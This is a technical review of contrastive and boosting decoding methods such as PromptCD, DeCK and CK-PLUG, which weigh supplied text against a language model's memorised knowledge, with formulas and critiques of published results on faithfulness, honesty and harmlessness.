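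Interrupting the reasoning to demand an answer introduces a different error. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, stopped GPT-OSS-120B after the first 10% of its reasoning on mathematics problems. It reached the correct answer about 92% of the time when allowed to continue freely, but only 22% of the time when they appended "Therefore, the final answer is" to force a reply. Wang and Zhu conclude that the model has the answer before it can state it. But continuing freely also gave it more room to calculate, so it may not have had the answer when they stopped it. In either case, the forced reply was a poor predictor of what the model would have written.

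For reasoning models, the practical alternative is to sample many complete responses under each prompt and count the answers. The log of the ratio of memorised to contextual answers then replaces the margin. This takes more compute than reading one set of logits, and rare answers need many samples, but it measures the output that users would see.

### Whether "alignment" is the right word

"Alignment" is a fair description of the direction of the shift, because probability moves towards the answer that the researchers want. It is less fair as an explanation, since it suggests that the model has responded to a request, and the published cases don't isolate such a response. A word's probability can also rise without a request, as "Promotion" did when Niu and colleagues put it before a question about mangoes.

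The term "latent alignment" would be justified when the supplied text stays the same but the margin narrows if the instruction favours the text and widens if it favours memory. The comparison of positive and negative prompts suggests that such cases exist. For the six published examples, "contextual shift" would be more accurate, since it leaves open whether the instruction or the false sentence moved the scores.

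## Can contrasting two prompts during decoding change the answer?

The memorised answer's initial advantage varies by question, so no single correction to the margin can fix all the published failures. Contrastive decoding estimates that advantage separately at each position. It scores the possible next tokens twice, once under conditions that favour the wanted behaviour and once under conditions that favour the unwanted one, then subtracts a multiple of the second log-probability from the first. PromptCD creates these conditions with a pair of opposing instructions.

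### From two models to two prompts

The original method, *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), compared two models from the same family, a large one such as OPT-13B and a much smaller one such as OPT-125M. Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more often, so subtracting the small model's log-probabilities should remove these faults from the large model's text.

On its own, however, the subtraction can rank nonsense above sensible answers. In one example, the large model gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of about three in a billion, but the small model's probability was so much lower that "NetMessage" outscored the sensible answer, "1961". The subtraction also scores easy tokens too low. After "unic", both models gave "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so the correct ending of "unicorn" scored close to zero. To prevent both errors, Li and colleagues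 used a plausibility filter, which excludes every token whose probability under the large model is less than a tenth of the top token's.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, needed only one model. Their method, context-aware decoding, scores each token with and without the supplied passage:

score = (1 + α) log P(with passage) − α log P(without passage)

A token's score rises if the passage makes the token more probable. With α set to 1, accuracy on counterfactual Natural Questions rose from 9.6% to 37.7% for LLaMA-30B. For the largest FLAN-T5 model tested, which had been trained to follow instructions, it rose only from 73.0% to 77.1%, and accuracy on the original passages fell from 85.5% to 82.5%.

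In *Instructive Decoding*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023) kept the input the same and changed the instruction. Their most effective variant added the sentence "Always respond with the opposite of what you're asked" to the second prompt, and they usually subtracted 0.3 times the resulting logits from the original ones. They scored responses with Rouge-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer. On 119 unfamiliar tasks, the average scores of four models rose by 1.1 to 1.4 points, for example from 48.05 to 49.47 for OpenSNI-7B. But scores on some tasks fell sharply, and the same model's score on word analogies dropped from 43.3 to 34.6.

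Alpaca-7B improved much more, from 23.6 to 31.4. But it also reached 31.2 when the second prompt had no instruction and 30.9 when random words replaced the instruction, so the opposite meaning contributed little to the gain.

Other researchers applied the same idea to safety. *ROSE Doesn't Do That* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the model's logits under a harmful system prompt from its logits under a safe one, which raised the safety scores of Alpaca models by up to 14 points. *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions* (2024) trains the two opposing prompts instead of writing them by hand. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) contrasts a custom persona with the default "You are a helpful assistant".

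Bi and colleagues present the contrast between instructions as new in PromptCD, but they don't cite Instructive Decoding or ROSE, which use nearly the same subtraction. PromptCD adds the plausibility filter and applies one procedure to faithfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

PromptCD also builds on the group's own DeCK, short for *Decoding by Contrasting Knowledge*. In DeCK, Bi and colleagues contrasted a prompt containing the new fact with the question alone:

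score = log P(question and new fact) − γ log P(question alone)

The coefficient γ sets the strength of the subtraction. Before subtracting, DeCK raises the logits of tokens that resemble words in the new fact, so the filter is less likely to exclude them. This step favours the new answer even without the contrast.

### How PromptCD chooses a token

PromptCD repeats five steps at each position of the response:

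1. Run the model on the question, the positive prompt and all the tokens generated so far. This gives each token x a probability P⁺(x).
2. Run it again with the negative prompt in place of the positive one. This gives P⁻(x).
3. Exclude every token for which P⁺(x) is less than λ times the highest P⁺. The threshold λ lies between 0 and 1.
4. Give each remaining token the score log P⁺(x) − γ log P⁻(x).
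5. Turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, choose a token, and append that same token to both sequences.

The last step keeps the text the same in both runs. If each run continued with its own choice, the two responses would soon differ, and subtracting the scores for one sentence from those for another would make no sense. The run with the negative prompt therefore continues from words the model might never have chosen under that prompt.

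Bi and colleagues set γ to 0.5 in all their tests on text. Dividing the formula for context-aware decoding by 1 + α turns it into PromptCD's formula, with

γ = α / (1 + α)

An α of 1 therefore corresponds to a γ of 0.5. Dividing all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so greedy decoding makes the same choice with either formula. With sampling, the division acts like a change in temperature.

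The formula also shows why γ should stay below 1. When the two prompts give identical probabilities, as they nearly do for many common words, the score is (1 − γ) log P. If γ is below 1, the tokens keep their original order. If γ is 1, they all tie. If γ is above 1, the order reverses, and the least probable token that passes the filter scores highest.

### When the contrast changes the answer

Let M⁺ be the margin between the memorised and contextual tokens under the positive prompt, and M⁻ the margin under the negative one. Subtracting the contextual token's score from the memorised token's gives

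difference = M⁺ − γM⁻

The contextual token wins when this difference is below zero. If the memorised token leads under the negative prompt, so that M⁻ is positive, the condition is

γ > M⁺ / M⁻

Contrasting avoids the problem with a fixed correction because the amount it subtracts from the margin, γM⁻, is larger on questions where memory is stronger.

The condition also determines how much the two prompts' margins must differ. Let d be the amount by which the negative prompt widens the margin compared with the positive one, so that M⁻ = M⁺ + d. At a γ of 0.5, the contextual answer wins only if d is larger than M⁺, the margin that remains under the positive prompt. Contrasting can amplify an effect of the prompt, but if the two prompts produce the same margin, no γ below 1 will change the answer.

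The filter also limits when contrasting can change the answer. If the memorised token ranks first under the positive prompt, the contextual token's probability is exp(−M⁺) times that of the memorised token. With λ at 0.1, the contextual token passes the filter only if M⁺ is at most 2.30. If M⁺ is larger, the filter removes the contextual token, and no value of γ can make the model choose it.

Bi and colleagues didn't publish logits under the negative prompt for their three failed cases, so the table uses the margin without the false fact in place of M⁻. DeCK makes the same comparison, apart from an extra step, but a prompt without the false fact is only a rough substitute for PromptCD's negative instruction. The published logits may also come from responses with different preceding words, whereas synchronised decoding would keep those words the same.

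| Contextual token | M⁺ | Stand-in for M⁻ | γ must exceed | Higher score at γ = 0.5, before filtering | Probability relative to the top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.516 | 7.055 | 0.07 | English, by 3.01 | 60% |
| Arabic | 1.294 | 2.003 | 0.65 | Spanish, by 0.29 | 27% |
| Australia | 4.636 | 13.657 | 0.34 | Australia, by 2.19 | 1% |

"English" wins with even a very weak contrast, because the prompt had already closed most of the gap. "Arabic" passes the filter easily but loses at the default γ, because the false fact narrowed the margin by only 0.7. For "Arabic" to win at γ = 0.5, the negative prompt would have to produce a margin above 2.59, favouring "Spanish" more than the bare question does. An instruction to answer from memory might do this, but the published data don't show whether it would.

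The filter rules out "Australia". A γ of 0.5 is more than enough for this token, but it has only about 1% of the probability of "Europe", so a filter at 0.1 removes it before the scores are compared. Keeping it would require a λ below 0.0097, which would also admit many implausible tokens. Bi and colleagues don't state the λ they used for text, so the 0.1 here comes from the original contrastive decoding, and a looser filter could change this result. Even then, "Australia" would have to beat both "Europe" and the third token that ranked above it.

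The subtraction can also turn a right answer into a wrong one when the passage and the model's memory agree. Suppose the right answer leads a rival by 2 with the passage and by 5 without it. At a γ of 0.5, contrasting the two prompts leaves the right answer behind by 0.5, because the subtraction penalizes it for being the answer the model would have given anyway. Lee, Park and Lim (2026) give an example of such a failure in *Two Views, Two Strengths*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B when the United States hockey team won the Olympics, with a passage that named 1960 and 1980. Plain sampling gave "1960", but with context-aware decoding the model answered "not provided".

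### DeCK's results on edited facts

Bi and colleagues first tested DeCK with prompts that contained only the new facts for each question. They compared it with IKE, a form of in-context editing that includes worked examples. The table shows accuracy with and without DeCK on MQuAKE and two datasets derived from it.

| Model | MQuAKE-3K | MQuAKE-2002 | MQuAKE-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-chat | 85.4% → 91.3% | 85.1% → 89.4% | 88.9% → 98.6% |
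| LLaMA-2-13B-chat | 63.8% → 84.6% | 64.1% → 84.4% | 55.2% → 89.7% |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 31.6% → 54.7% | 32.5% → 55.9% | 14.3% → 45.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 34.1% → 46.7% | 35.6% → 48.5% | 15.6% → 19.2% |

Accuracy rose in all twelve comparisons. The improvement of "up to 219%" in the paper's abstract is for LLaMA-3 on the hard set, where accuracy rose by 31.4 percentage points from a low start. DeCK also helped on stubborn facts. The 7B model's accuracy rose from 56.4% to 72.3% on the easier of the two stubborn sets and from 37.8% to 55.9% on the harder one.

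The contrast produced only part of this gain. Without the step that raises the logits of tokens resembling the new fact, the 7B model scored 89.1% on MQuAKE-3K, so the contrast added 3.7 points to IKE's 85.4%. The extra step added another 2.2 points.

The changes in rank come closest to testing latent alignment directly. Bi and colleagues took new answers that IKE had left in second place and measured their rank again with DeCK. The average rank went from 2 to 1.6 for the 7B model and to 1.4 for the 13B model, so at least 40% and 60% of these answers, respectively, must have reached first place.

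Answers that had ranked between 51st and 100th rose to an average rank of about 6. The filter makes this rise harder to explain by contrasting alone, since a token in 51st place has a probability of at most 2% and would pass a filter set at 0.1 only if the top token had less than 20%. The extra step or a looser filter probably contributed.

The gains were much smaller in a more realistic test, where the system had to find the relevant facts in a memory holding the edits for all 1,000 test cases. IKE's accuracy on MQuAKE-3K was only 20.7% with the 7B model, and DeCK raised it to 22.4%. On MQuAKE-2002, DeCK lowered IKE's accuracy slightly, from 20.6% to 20.4% with the 7B model and from 18.8% to 18.4% with the 13B model. The gains were larger with MeLLo, which checks the answer to each step against the stored facts. Its accuracy with the 7B model rose from 32.6% to 43.1% on MQuAKE-3K, but only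 from 5.1% to 5.8% on the hard set.

IKE's drop from 85.4% to 20.7% suggests that finding the right fact had become the main difficulty. Contrasting the prompts can't solve that problem, because it strengthens the influence of whatever text the system retrieves, even if that text contains the wrong fact.

### PromptCD against the best prompt

Bi and colleagues tested how PromptCD affects the faithfulness of four models on counterfactual Natural Questions, ConFiQA and CoConflictQA, which all pair questions with passages that contradict the model's memory. They compared it with using no special prompt and with two prompts from earlier research. The attributed prompt asks for the answer according to the given text. The opinion-based prompt presents the text as a narrator's statement and asks what the narrator would answer.

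The table gives the results on Natural Questions as percentages. Each cell lists ConR (matches with the text) first and ParR (matches with memory) second.

| Model | No special prompt | Attributed prompt | Opinion-based prompt | PromptCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-chat | 43.4 / 43.8 | 64.4 / 22.0 | 74.6 / 15.4 | 76.0 / 6.4 |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 43.9 / 34.1 | 74.4 / 41.4 | 70.0 / 21.0 | 72.7 / 6.6 |
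| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 46.2 / 58.6 | 71.6 / 25.6 | 73.4 / 17.0 | 86.2 / 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.4 / 32.4 | 82.4 / 17.6 | 82.6 / 21.8 | 90.4 / 14.4 |

PromptCD's measured gain depends heavily on the baseline. It raised LLaMA-2's share of faithful answers by 32.6 points compared with no special prompt, but the opinion-based prompt alone raised it by 31.2 points, with no extra computation per token beyond reading a slightly different prompt. On LLaMA-3, PromptCD did 1.7 points worse than the attributed prompt. It helped Mistral and Qwen2.5 more, beating their best prompts by 12.8 and 7.8 points.

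Across twelve combinations of model and test, PromptCD raised the rate of faithful answers by an average of 22.8 points over no special prompt, but by only 3.1 points over whichever prompt did best. Half of the gains over the best prompt were below 2 points, and on ConFiQA, LLaMA-3 did 0.3 points worse with PromptCD than with its best prompt.

The reduction in memorised answers is clearer. PromptCD produced fewer of them than either prompt in all twelve combinations, averaging 5.1 points below the lower of the two. The difference was between 3.2 and 14.4 points on Natural Questions and between 1.6 and 3.6 on the other two sets. The second measure matters because a prompt can increase both kinds of answer. With LLaMA-3, the attributed prompt gave slightly more responses that matched the text, but it also raised the share that matched memory from 34.1% to 41.4%. With PromptCD, that share was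 6.6%.

Bi and colleagues write that PromptCD consistently had the lowest rate of memorised answers, but Qwen2.5 on ConFiQA is an exception. It gave the memorised answer in 15.4% of its responses without a special prompt and in 29.5% with PromptCD. Its share of faithful answers also rose, from 43.8% to 91.8%. The two shares with PromptCD add up to 121%, so at least 21% of those responses must have contained both answers.

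The comparison does not include PromptCD's own positive prompt with γ set to zero, which would isolate the effect of subtracting. Unless that prompt matched one of the two baselines, part of the remaining gain could come from its better wording.

### Honesty and harmlessness

Bi and colleagues tested honesty with TruthfulQA, the test built around common misconceptions. On its strictest multiple-choice measure, PromptCD raised LLaMA-2's score from 33.7% to 42.6% and LLaMA-3's from 32.0% to 49.2%, and it beat the other methods on all four models.

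They also had the models write longer texts and used GPT-4.1-nano to estimate the share of individual claims that were accurate. That share rose by 2.8 to 10.3 points. On Qwen2.5, however, PromptCD reached only 34.3%, compared with 36.9% for RECITE, a prompting method in which the model first writes out relevant facts from memory.

The largest changes were in harmlessness. SafeEdit combines harmful questions with prompts written to get past a model's safety training, and a trained classifier judges whether the responses are safe. PromptCD raised the share of safe responses from 40.6% to 96.7% for LLaMA-2, from 12.2% to 95.3% for LLaMA-3 and from 17.6% to 76.0% for Qwen2.5. Mistral's share rose from 9.9% to only 38.7%, so most of the attacks on it still succeeded.

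Some of these improvements made the text less fluent. LLaMA-3's fluency score fell from 7.46 to 5.95 and Qwen2.5's from 8.01 to 6.44. DINM, which edits the model layers it links to harmful output, made 99.3% of LLaMA-3's responses safe but lowered the model's fluency score to 1.50.

The harmlessness results have no baseline with the safe prompt alone. A prompt alone accounted for most of the gain in faithfulness, so it could also account for much of the gain in harmlessness. Zhong and colleagues compared ROSE with a safe system prompt alone. ChatGPT, as the judge, preferred ROSE's responses more often for all four models and on all four sets of dangerous questions, so contrasting can improve safety beyond what the prompt alone achieves. However, ROSE raised average accuracy on a large multiple-choice safety test by only about one point.

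### Contrasting only the instruction

Lee and colleagues provide the cleanest test of contrasting instructions. They applied Instructive Decoding with one prompt that told the model to answer "using the passage" and another that told it to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge. Because both prompts contained the same passage, only the instructions could make their outputs differ. The baseline used the first prompt alone, so any gain was beyond what that prompt achieved by itself.

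Contrasting instructions can change the answer, but it left most errors on false passages uncorrected. Six models answered questions from two sets with false passages and three with true ones. The sets with false passages were counterfactual Natural Questions and FaithEval, a multiple-choice test in which the passage supports a false option. The contrast raised the average score on false passages from 60.3 to 66.0 and left the average on true passages at 74.7. On false passages, it corrected 21.5% of the baseline's wrong answers and introduced errors in 3.7% of the baseline's correct ones.

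The averages also hide differences between models. Llama-3.1-8B gained 8.1 points on false passages but lost 4.3 on true ones. Qwen3-1.7B lost 1.1 points on false passages and 3.3 on true ones. Mistral-7B gained on both, partly because the contrast shortened its answers and the scoring penalises extra words.

These models sampled their answers, but Lee and colleagues repeated the test with greedy decoding on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The contrast raised the two models' average score on false passages from 55.9 to 63.9. Without it, they had scored about 55.5 under sampling, so switching from greedy decoding to sampling made almost no difference. This agrees with the calculation from the six published cases, in which sampling gained some faithful answers and lost others.

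Lee and colleagues also measured how much each part of the prompt shifted the choice between the two answers on counterfactual Natural Questions. They used the log-probabilities of the complete answers, so the figures can be larger than single-token margins. Replacing the instruction with its opposite shifted the choice towards memory by 1.4 to 8.4, depending on the model, while replacing the passage with one from another question shifted it by 16.5 to 41.3.

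These figures correspond to d in the condition above. They suggest that contrasting instructions at a γ of 0.5 can overcome only a modest lead, while removing the passage produces a much larger difference to amplify. Context-aware decoding removes the passage, and it gained more on false passages (7.8 points). But it lost 2.1 points on true passages, where it turned 7.1% of the correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 5.3% for contrasting instructions.

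This happens because the passage influences the answer whether or not it contradicts memory, whereas the instruction matters mostly when it does. When Lee and colleagues restored the original passages, the instruction's effect on the tokens the models had sampled fell by 59%, while the passage's effect fell by 31%. They therefore subtracted the two effects separately:

score = ℓ + γ_D(ℓ − ℓ_D) + γ_E(ℓ − ℓ_E)

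Here ℓ is a token's log-probability under the full prompt, ℓ_D is its log-probability with the opposite instruction, and ℓ_E is its log-probability with another question's passage. With γ_D = 1 and γ_E = 0.5, the average score rose by 7.2 points on false passages and 0.8 points on true ones. This method corrected 22.1% of the wrong answers on false passages, barely more than contrasting the instructions alone, but it made only half as many right answers wrong (1.8%).

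The method also added to the effect of a stronger prompt. Without contrasts, telling the models to use only the passage, even if it contradicted their prior knowledge, raised the score on counterfactual Natural Questions from 56.9 to 60.3. Adding the separate contrasts to this prompt raised it to 66.8.

### How strong the contrast should be

Bi and colleagues tried three values of γ with LLaMA-2-7B-chat. Each figure in the table is an average over several tests or measures.

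| Behaviour | γ = 0.2 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (ConR) | 77.3 | 78.9 | 70.5 |
| Honesty (multiple choice) | 39.6 | 46.8 | 44.9 |
| Harmlessness | 83.3 | 90.0 | 85.3 |

The opinion-based prompt alone averaged 76.8 on the same faithfulness tests. PromptCD scored only half a point better than that at a γ of 0.2, and 6.3 points worse at 0.8.

DeCK was far more sensitive to γ. Its best γ on MQuAKE-3K was 0.2. At 0.5, PromptCD's default, the 7B model's accuracy fell from 85.4% without DeCK to 80.2%, and the 13B model's fell from 63.8% to 48.5%. The difference is plausible given Lee and colleagues' measurements, since removing a fact from the prompt changes the scores more than reversing an instruction does. DeCK's models also wrote out their reasoning, so the subtraction could cause an error at more tokens.

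A γ of 0.2 worked best across DeCK's test set, but it is too small for two of the three published failures in the worked cases. It would be enough for "English" but not for "Arabic" or "Australia". A γ of 0.66 would be enough for "Arabic", but the same value would apply to every other token and question. CK-PLUG, which the same group introduced in 2025, instead adjusts the balance between text and memory from token to token.

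Lee and colleagues tested a wider range of contrast strengths and chose the strength using separate development questions. For the contrast between instructions, the best setting corresponds to a γ of about 0.67, where the average over false and true passages was 3.1 points higher than with plain sampling. At a γ of about 0.89, the average was 10.9 points lower than with plain sampling.

### What the filter prevents

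To test the plausibility filter, Bi and colleagues counted the responses to Natural Questions that contained either the memorised answer or the one in the text. A response with neither is usually irrelevant or garbled.

| Model | PromptCD without the filter | PromptCD with the filter | Plain decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 30.7% | 77.8% | 78.9% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 53.8% | 85.5% | 83.7% |
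| Mistral-7B | 49.9% | 91.7% | 92.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.4% | 89.8% | 88.8% |

PromptCD clearly depends on the filter, even though the filter can exclude a faithful answer such as "Australia". The gap between its results with and without the filter is 27 to 47 points. The scoring must have differed from that of the main faithfulness test, because the table reports 85.5%, while LLaMA-3's responses under PromptCD in the main test matched the text in 72.7% of cases and memory in 6.6%, at most 79.3% together. The gap is too large for this difference in scoring to change the conclusion.

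### The cost of running the model twice

The model has to do a calculation for both prompts at each new token, which slows generation. With PromptCD, the average time per token on Natural Questions rose from 36.0 to 64.9 milliseconds for LLaMA-2-7B, from 51.4 to 89.5 for LLaMA-2-13B and from 42.2 to 69.8 for LLaMA-3-8B, or by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8. LLaMA-2-7B with PromptCD was slower than LLaMA-2-13B without it. Bi and colleagues reported a similar factor of about 1.6 for DeCK. Lee and colleagues used three prompts, and generation took 3.1 times as long as plain sampling.

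Bi and colleagues argue that running the model a second time is worthwhile in medicine, finance and law, where errors can do serious harm. Their argument is more convincing when the priority is avoiding memorised answers than when it is producing more faithful ones, because a well-chosen prompt achieves most of the gain in faithfulness without a second run. Whether the supplied text is correct also matters in these fields, because contrasting prompts makes a model more likely to repeat the text's errors.

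These methods also need the model's next-token probabilities at every step. Someone who runs an open model has them, but an online service that returns only finished text doesn't provide them.

*Accept or Repair* (2026) describes a way to apply the contrast only where it seems necessary. The model first answers normally, and the system keeps the answer if a word-matching test finds it in the passage. Otherwise, the model answers again with contrastive decoding. This protects correct answers that the passage states outright, such as "1960" in the hockey question. But the test could accept a memorised answer that the passage mentions in a different context.

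## When should the supplied text win, and can decoding tell?

The tests of PromptCD and DeCK count an answer as a success when it matches the supplied text, even if the text is false. Whether that is the right standard depends on what the user wants and how reliable the text is.

### The case for each source

Researchers who want the supplied text to win are usually thinking of summaries, recent facts or questions about a particular document. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, give an example where the model's memory is out of date. A passage reports that a 2012 survey measured the Great Wall of China at 21,196 kilometres, but the model answers with the older figure of 8,850 kilometres.

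Other researchers think a model's memory should sometimes override the supplied text. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, recall that in May 2024 a search engine advised people to put glue in pizza sauce and to eat a rock a day. Both answers were faithful to retrieved pages, one a forum joke and the other a satirical article. Pham and Tran don't recommend always trusting memory either, because models are reliable on popular subjects but much less so on obscure ones.

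*HealthContradict* (2025), a set of biomedical questions, measures two kinds of error. A model over-relies on memory when it answers a question wrongly and keeps that answer after reading a correct text. It is vulnerable to misleading context when it answers correctly without a text but switches to a wrong answer after reading a false one. A method that simply pushes answers towards the text should reduce the first error and increase the second.

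Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, argue that the user's intent should decide. Someone who asks what a policy document requires wants the document's answer, even if that answer is wrong, while someone who asks what is true wants the model to treat the document as evidence. A prompt can state either preference. One prompt in *FutureBench* (2026) tells the model to prefer the context when it conflicts with the model's own knowledge. Another tells it to check first whether the context is reliable, which helps only if the model can judge reliability.

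### CK-PLUG and confidence gain

CK-PLUG, which Bi and colleagues introduced in *Parameters vs. Context* in March 2025, lets the user choose how far to rely on each source. Like context-aware decoding, it computes the next-token probabilities with and without the text. It then changes the scores only where the text has made the model less certain, which it measures by entropy:

H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

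Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. Confidence gain is the fall in entropy after the text is added:

CG = H₀ − H₁

Here H₀ is the entropy without the text and H₁ the entropy with it. On Natural Questions, Bi and colleagues found that supporting passages clearly lowered the entropy of answer tokens, while false passages tended to raise it. They therefore treat a negative gain as a sign of conflict. Where the gain is zero or positive, CK-PLUG leaves the probabilities alone. Where it is negative, each candidate token receives this score:

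score = α log P₀ + (1 − α)(log P₁ − log P₀)

P₀ is the token's probability without the text, P₁ is its probability with the text, and α runs from 0 to 1. Collecting the terms makes the effect of α easier to see:

score = (1 − α) log P₁ + (2α − 1) log P₀

When α is 1, only memory counts. When α is 0.5, the second term is zero, so the tokens rank in the same order as in ordinary decoding with the text. When α is 0, the formula subtracts all of log P₀, giving the contrast from the previous section with γ set to 1.

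Suppose again that the vocabulary has three tokens and the supplied text gives "English" as the answer:

| Prompt | French | English | Italian | Entropy | Confidence gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.57 | |
| With a text that partly sways the model | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 1.23 | −0.67 |
| With a text that sways it almost fully | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.28 | +0.29 |

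In the second row the gain is negative, so CK-PLUG acts. An α of 0 gives "English" a probability of 85%, and an α of 1 gives "French" 90%. In the third row the gain is positive, so the model answers "English" regardless of α. A user who set α to 1 because the documents were unreliable would get no protection from the most persuasive ones.

### How far the setting moves the answers

The table shows Llama-3-8B's results on counterfactual Natural Questions.

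| Setting | Matches the text | Matches memory | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 43.9% | 34.1% | 43.5% |
| α = 0 | 63.5% | 7.3% | 9.9% |
| α = 0.5 | 44.7% | 32.5% | 42.1% |
| α = 1 | 22.5% | 57.6% | 71.9% |

The results range widely, from 9.9% to 71.9%, and the result at an α of 0.5 is close to ordinary decoding, as the formula predicts. (The paper's text gives the baseline as 42.1%, but the table lists that figure for an α of 0.5.) Prompts alone produced more faithful answers than CK-PLUG at an α of 0. In the later PromptCD tests, the attributed prompt reached 74.4% with the same model, though it left far more memorised answers. For the opposite setting, the obvious comparison is leaving the text out of the prompt, but Bi and colleagues didn't test that on these questions.

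At α = 0, CK-PLUG also lacks the protection that the plausibility filter gives other contrastive methods. It takes its candidates from the tokens with the highest P₀ and those with the highest ratio of P₁ to P₀. The token with the highest ratio is therefore always a candidate, however improbable it is, and at α = 0 it is chosen. One published answer at this setting contains the non-word "Dynastyczal" and turns Prague into "Pragma".

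Restricting the changes to tokens with negative gain appears to prevent worse damage. Without this restriction, the share of Llama-3 responses that contained either answer fell from 82.4% to 53.8% at α = 0. However, for all four models, the figures without the restriction are identical to those PromptCD reports for removing its plausibility filter, which is a different change to a different method. It is unclear which experiment produced the numbers, and this weakens the evidence for both safeguards.

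### Setting α automatically

Lee and colleagues list several ways in which later methods set the strength of a contrast, including the model's confidence and the difference between its two distributions. CK-PLUG's automatic version uses the two entropies:

α = H₁ / (H₀ + H₁)

The less certain the model is with the text, the more weight memory receives. But CK-PLUG acts only when H₁ is larger than H₀, so the automatic α is always above 0.5 and can only move the model towards memory. In the second row of the example, α would be 0.68 and the probability of "French" would rise from 50% to 67%. That helps if the text is false but hurts if the text corrects an outdated memory.

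The appendix of *Parameters vs. Context* adds a stricter condition for each model, CG < εH₁, with ε set to −1, −2 or −3. H₀ can't be negative, so CG can't fall below −H₁, and the condition as printed would never hold. The experiments must have used a different rule.

Bi and colleagues tested the automatic version on six tasks: open questions, multi-step questions, fact-checking, filling in missing attributes, long explanations and dialogue. Each test had 1,000 examples, each with ten retrieved Wikipedia passages. Compared with ordinary decoding from the same passages, scores rose in 20 of 24 model-task combinations and fell in four. The average change was about one point. The largest gain was on fact-checking with Llama-2, from 66.2% to 72.6%, and the largest loss was 1.4 points on missing attributes with Qwen2.5. The tests didn't separate correct passages from false ones, so they can't show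 whether the entropy rule detects errors.

### Raising the scores of words in the text

Context-Fidelity Boosting, which Zhang and colleagues published in April 2026, adds a bonus to the logit of every token that appears in the supplied text. It borrows the technique from watermarking, which makes a model favour certain tokens so that software can later recognise its output. The bonus has three versions:

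- **Static:** every token in the text receives the same bonus, δ.
- **Context-aware:** the bonus is δ_min + (δ_max − δ_min)D. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure from 0 to 1 of how much the next-token distributions with and without the text differ.
- **Token-aware:** the context-aware bonus is larger for tokens that receive more attention or are closer in meaning to the rest of the text.

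In the France case, any static bonus above 0.516 would put "English" ahead of "French", because the false sentence contains "English" but not "French". The Blur case would need a bonus above 4.636, which would also raise the score of every other word in the passage.

The table compares these versions with two contrastive methods on Llama-3-8B. AdaCAD is a form of context-aware decoding that uses the divergence D as the contrast strength.

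| Method | Accuracy where text and memory agree | Accuracy on counterfactual Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding | 66.8% | 58.5% |
| AdaCAD | 48.4% | 86.5% |
| Static boosting | 73.1% | 34.9% |
| Context-aware boosting | 73.1% | 34.9% |
| Token-aware boosting | 73.4% | 32.4% |

Boosting did best where the sources agreed and worst where they conflicted, while AdaCAD did the reverse. Scaling the bonus by the divergence made almost no difference. Zhang and colleagues' comparison doesn't show how much boosting adds over ordinary decoding, because they didn't include it.

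Boosting is better suited to summaries, which should follow the supplied text. On very short news summaries, context-aware boosting raised Llama-3's score on an automatic test of factual consistency to 66.9, compared with 51.9 for the best contrastive method. In a separate evaluation of summaries and answers, human raters gave token-aware boosting 4.31 out of 5 for faithfulness and AdaCAD 4.03. The versions differ in speed, with a longer news summary taking 1.4 seconds with static boosting, 2.0 with context-aware boosting and 10.4 with token-aware boosting.

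### Looking for the conflict in hidden states

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, look for the conflict before the model starts its answer. Their system, ProbeRAG, has three steps:

1. GPT-4o splits the retrieved text into single facts, and the system keeps the ten most similar to the question.
2. The model reads each fact, and a probe classifies the resulting hidden state as agreeing or conflicting with memory. The system puts tags around the conflicting facts.
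3. A fine-tuned version of the model answers from the tagged text. Its training rewarded correct answers and, with a weight of 0.1, attention to the tagged facts.

The probe learned from 1,000 MQuAKE examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, it detected conflicts between the text and the model's memory with 97.3% accuracy on other MQuAKE facts and 82.2% to 87.5% accuracy on three different test sets. An earlier study, *Towards Knowledge Checking in Retrieval-augmented Generation* (2024), also tests whether a text matches the model's "internal belief". Neither test establishes whether the text or the model's memory is right, and ProbeRAG always resolves the conflict in favour of the text. When the text is false, a more accurate probe would make the system more likely to repeat it.

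On ConFiQA's single-step questions, ProbeRAG raised the share of answers that exactly matched the text from 49.0% to 91.7%, compared with 77.7% for the best competing method. But a version without the probe reached 86.4%, so most of the gain came from the other steps, probably in large part from fine-tuning on 13,500 ConFiQA examples. The probe mattered more on FaithEval, where the score was 64.4% with it and 47.6% without it, below the original model's 53.1%. Besides the fine-tuning, ProbeRAG needs a GPT-4o call and extra model runs for each question.

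### Detecting a conflict and judging it

Pham and Tran explain why a sign of conflict can't settle which source to believe. When the text and memory give different answers, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the text is the correct one:

log odds after the signal = log odds before it + log [P(signal | text right) / P(signal | memory right)]

If the signal is equally likely in both cases, the last term is zero and the odds don't change. The divergence AdaCAD uses has this weakness because it is symmetric, so swapping the distributions with and without the text leaves it the same.

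They tested this with GRACE, a set of questions that each come with several versions of the supporting facts, including a correct one and a false one. With false facts, AdaCAD's average contrast strength on Llama-3.1-8B was 0.375 when the model knew the right answer and 0.367 when it didn't. On 267 questions where the model knew the answer but the facts were false, ordinary decoding gave a wrong answer 19.9% of the time, context-aware decoding 47.9% and AdaCAD 69.7%. Each method was right only 11% to 13% of the time. The contrast mostly turned refusals to answer into errors. With correct facts, AdaCAD scored highest.

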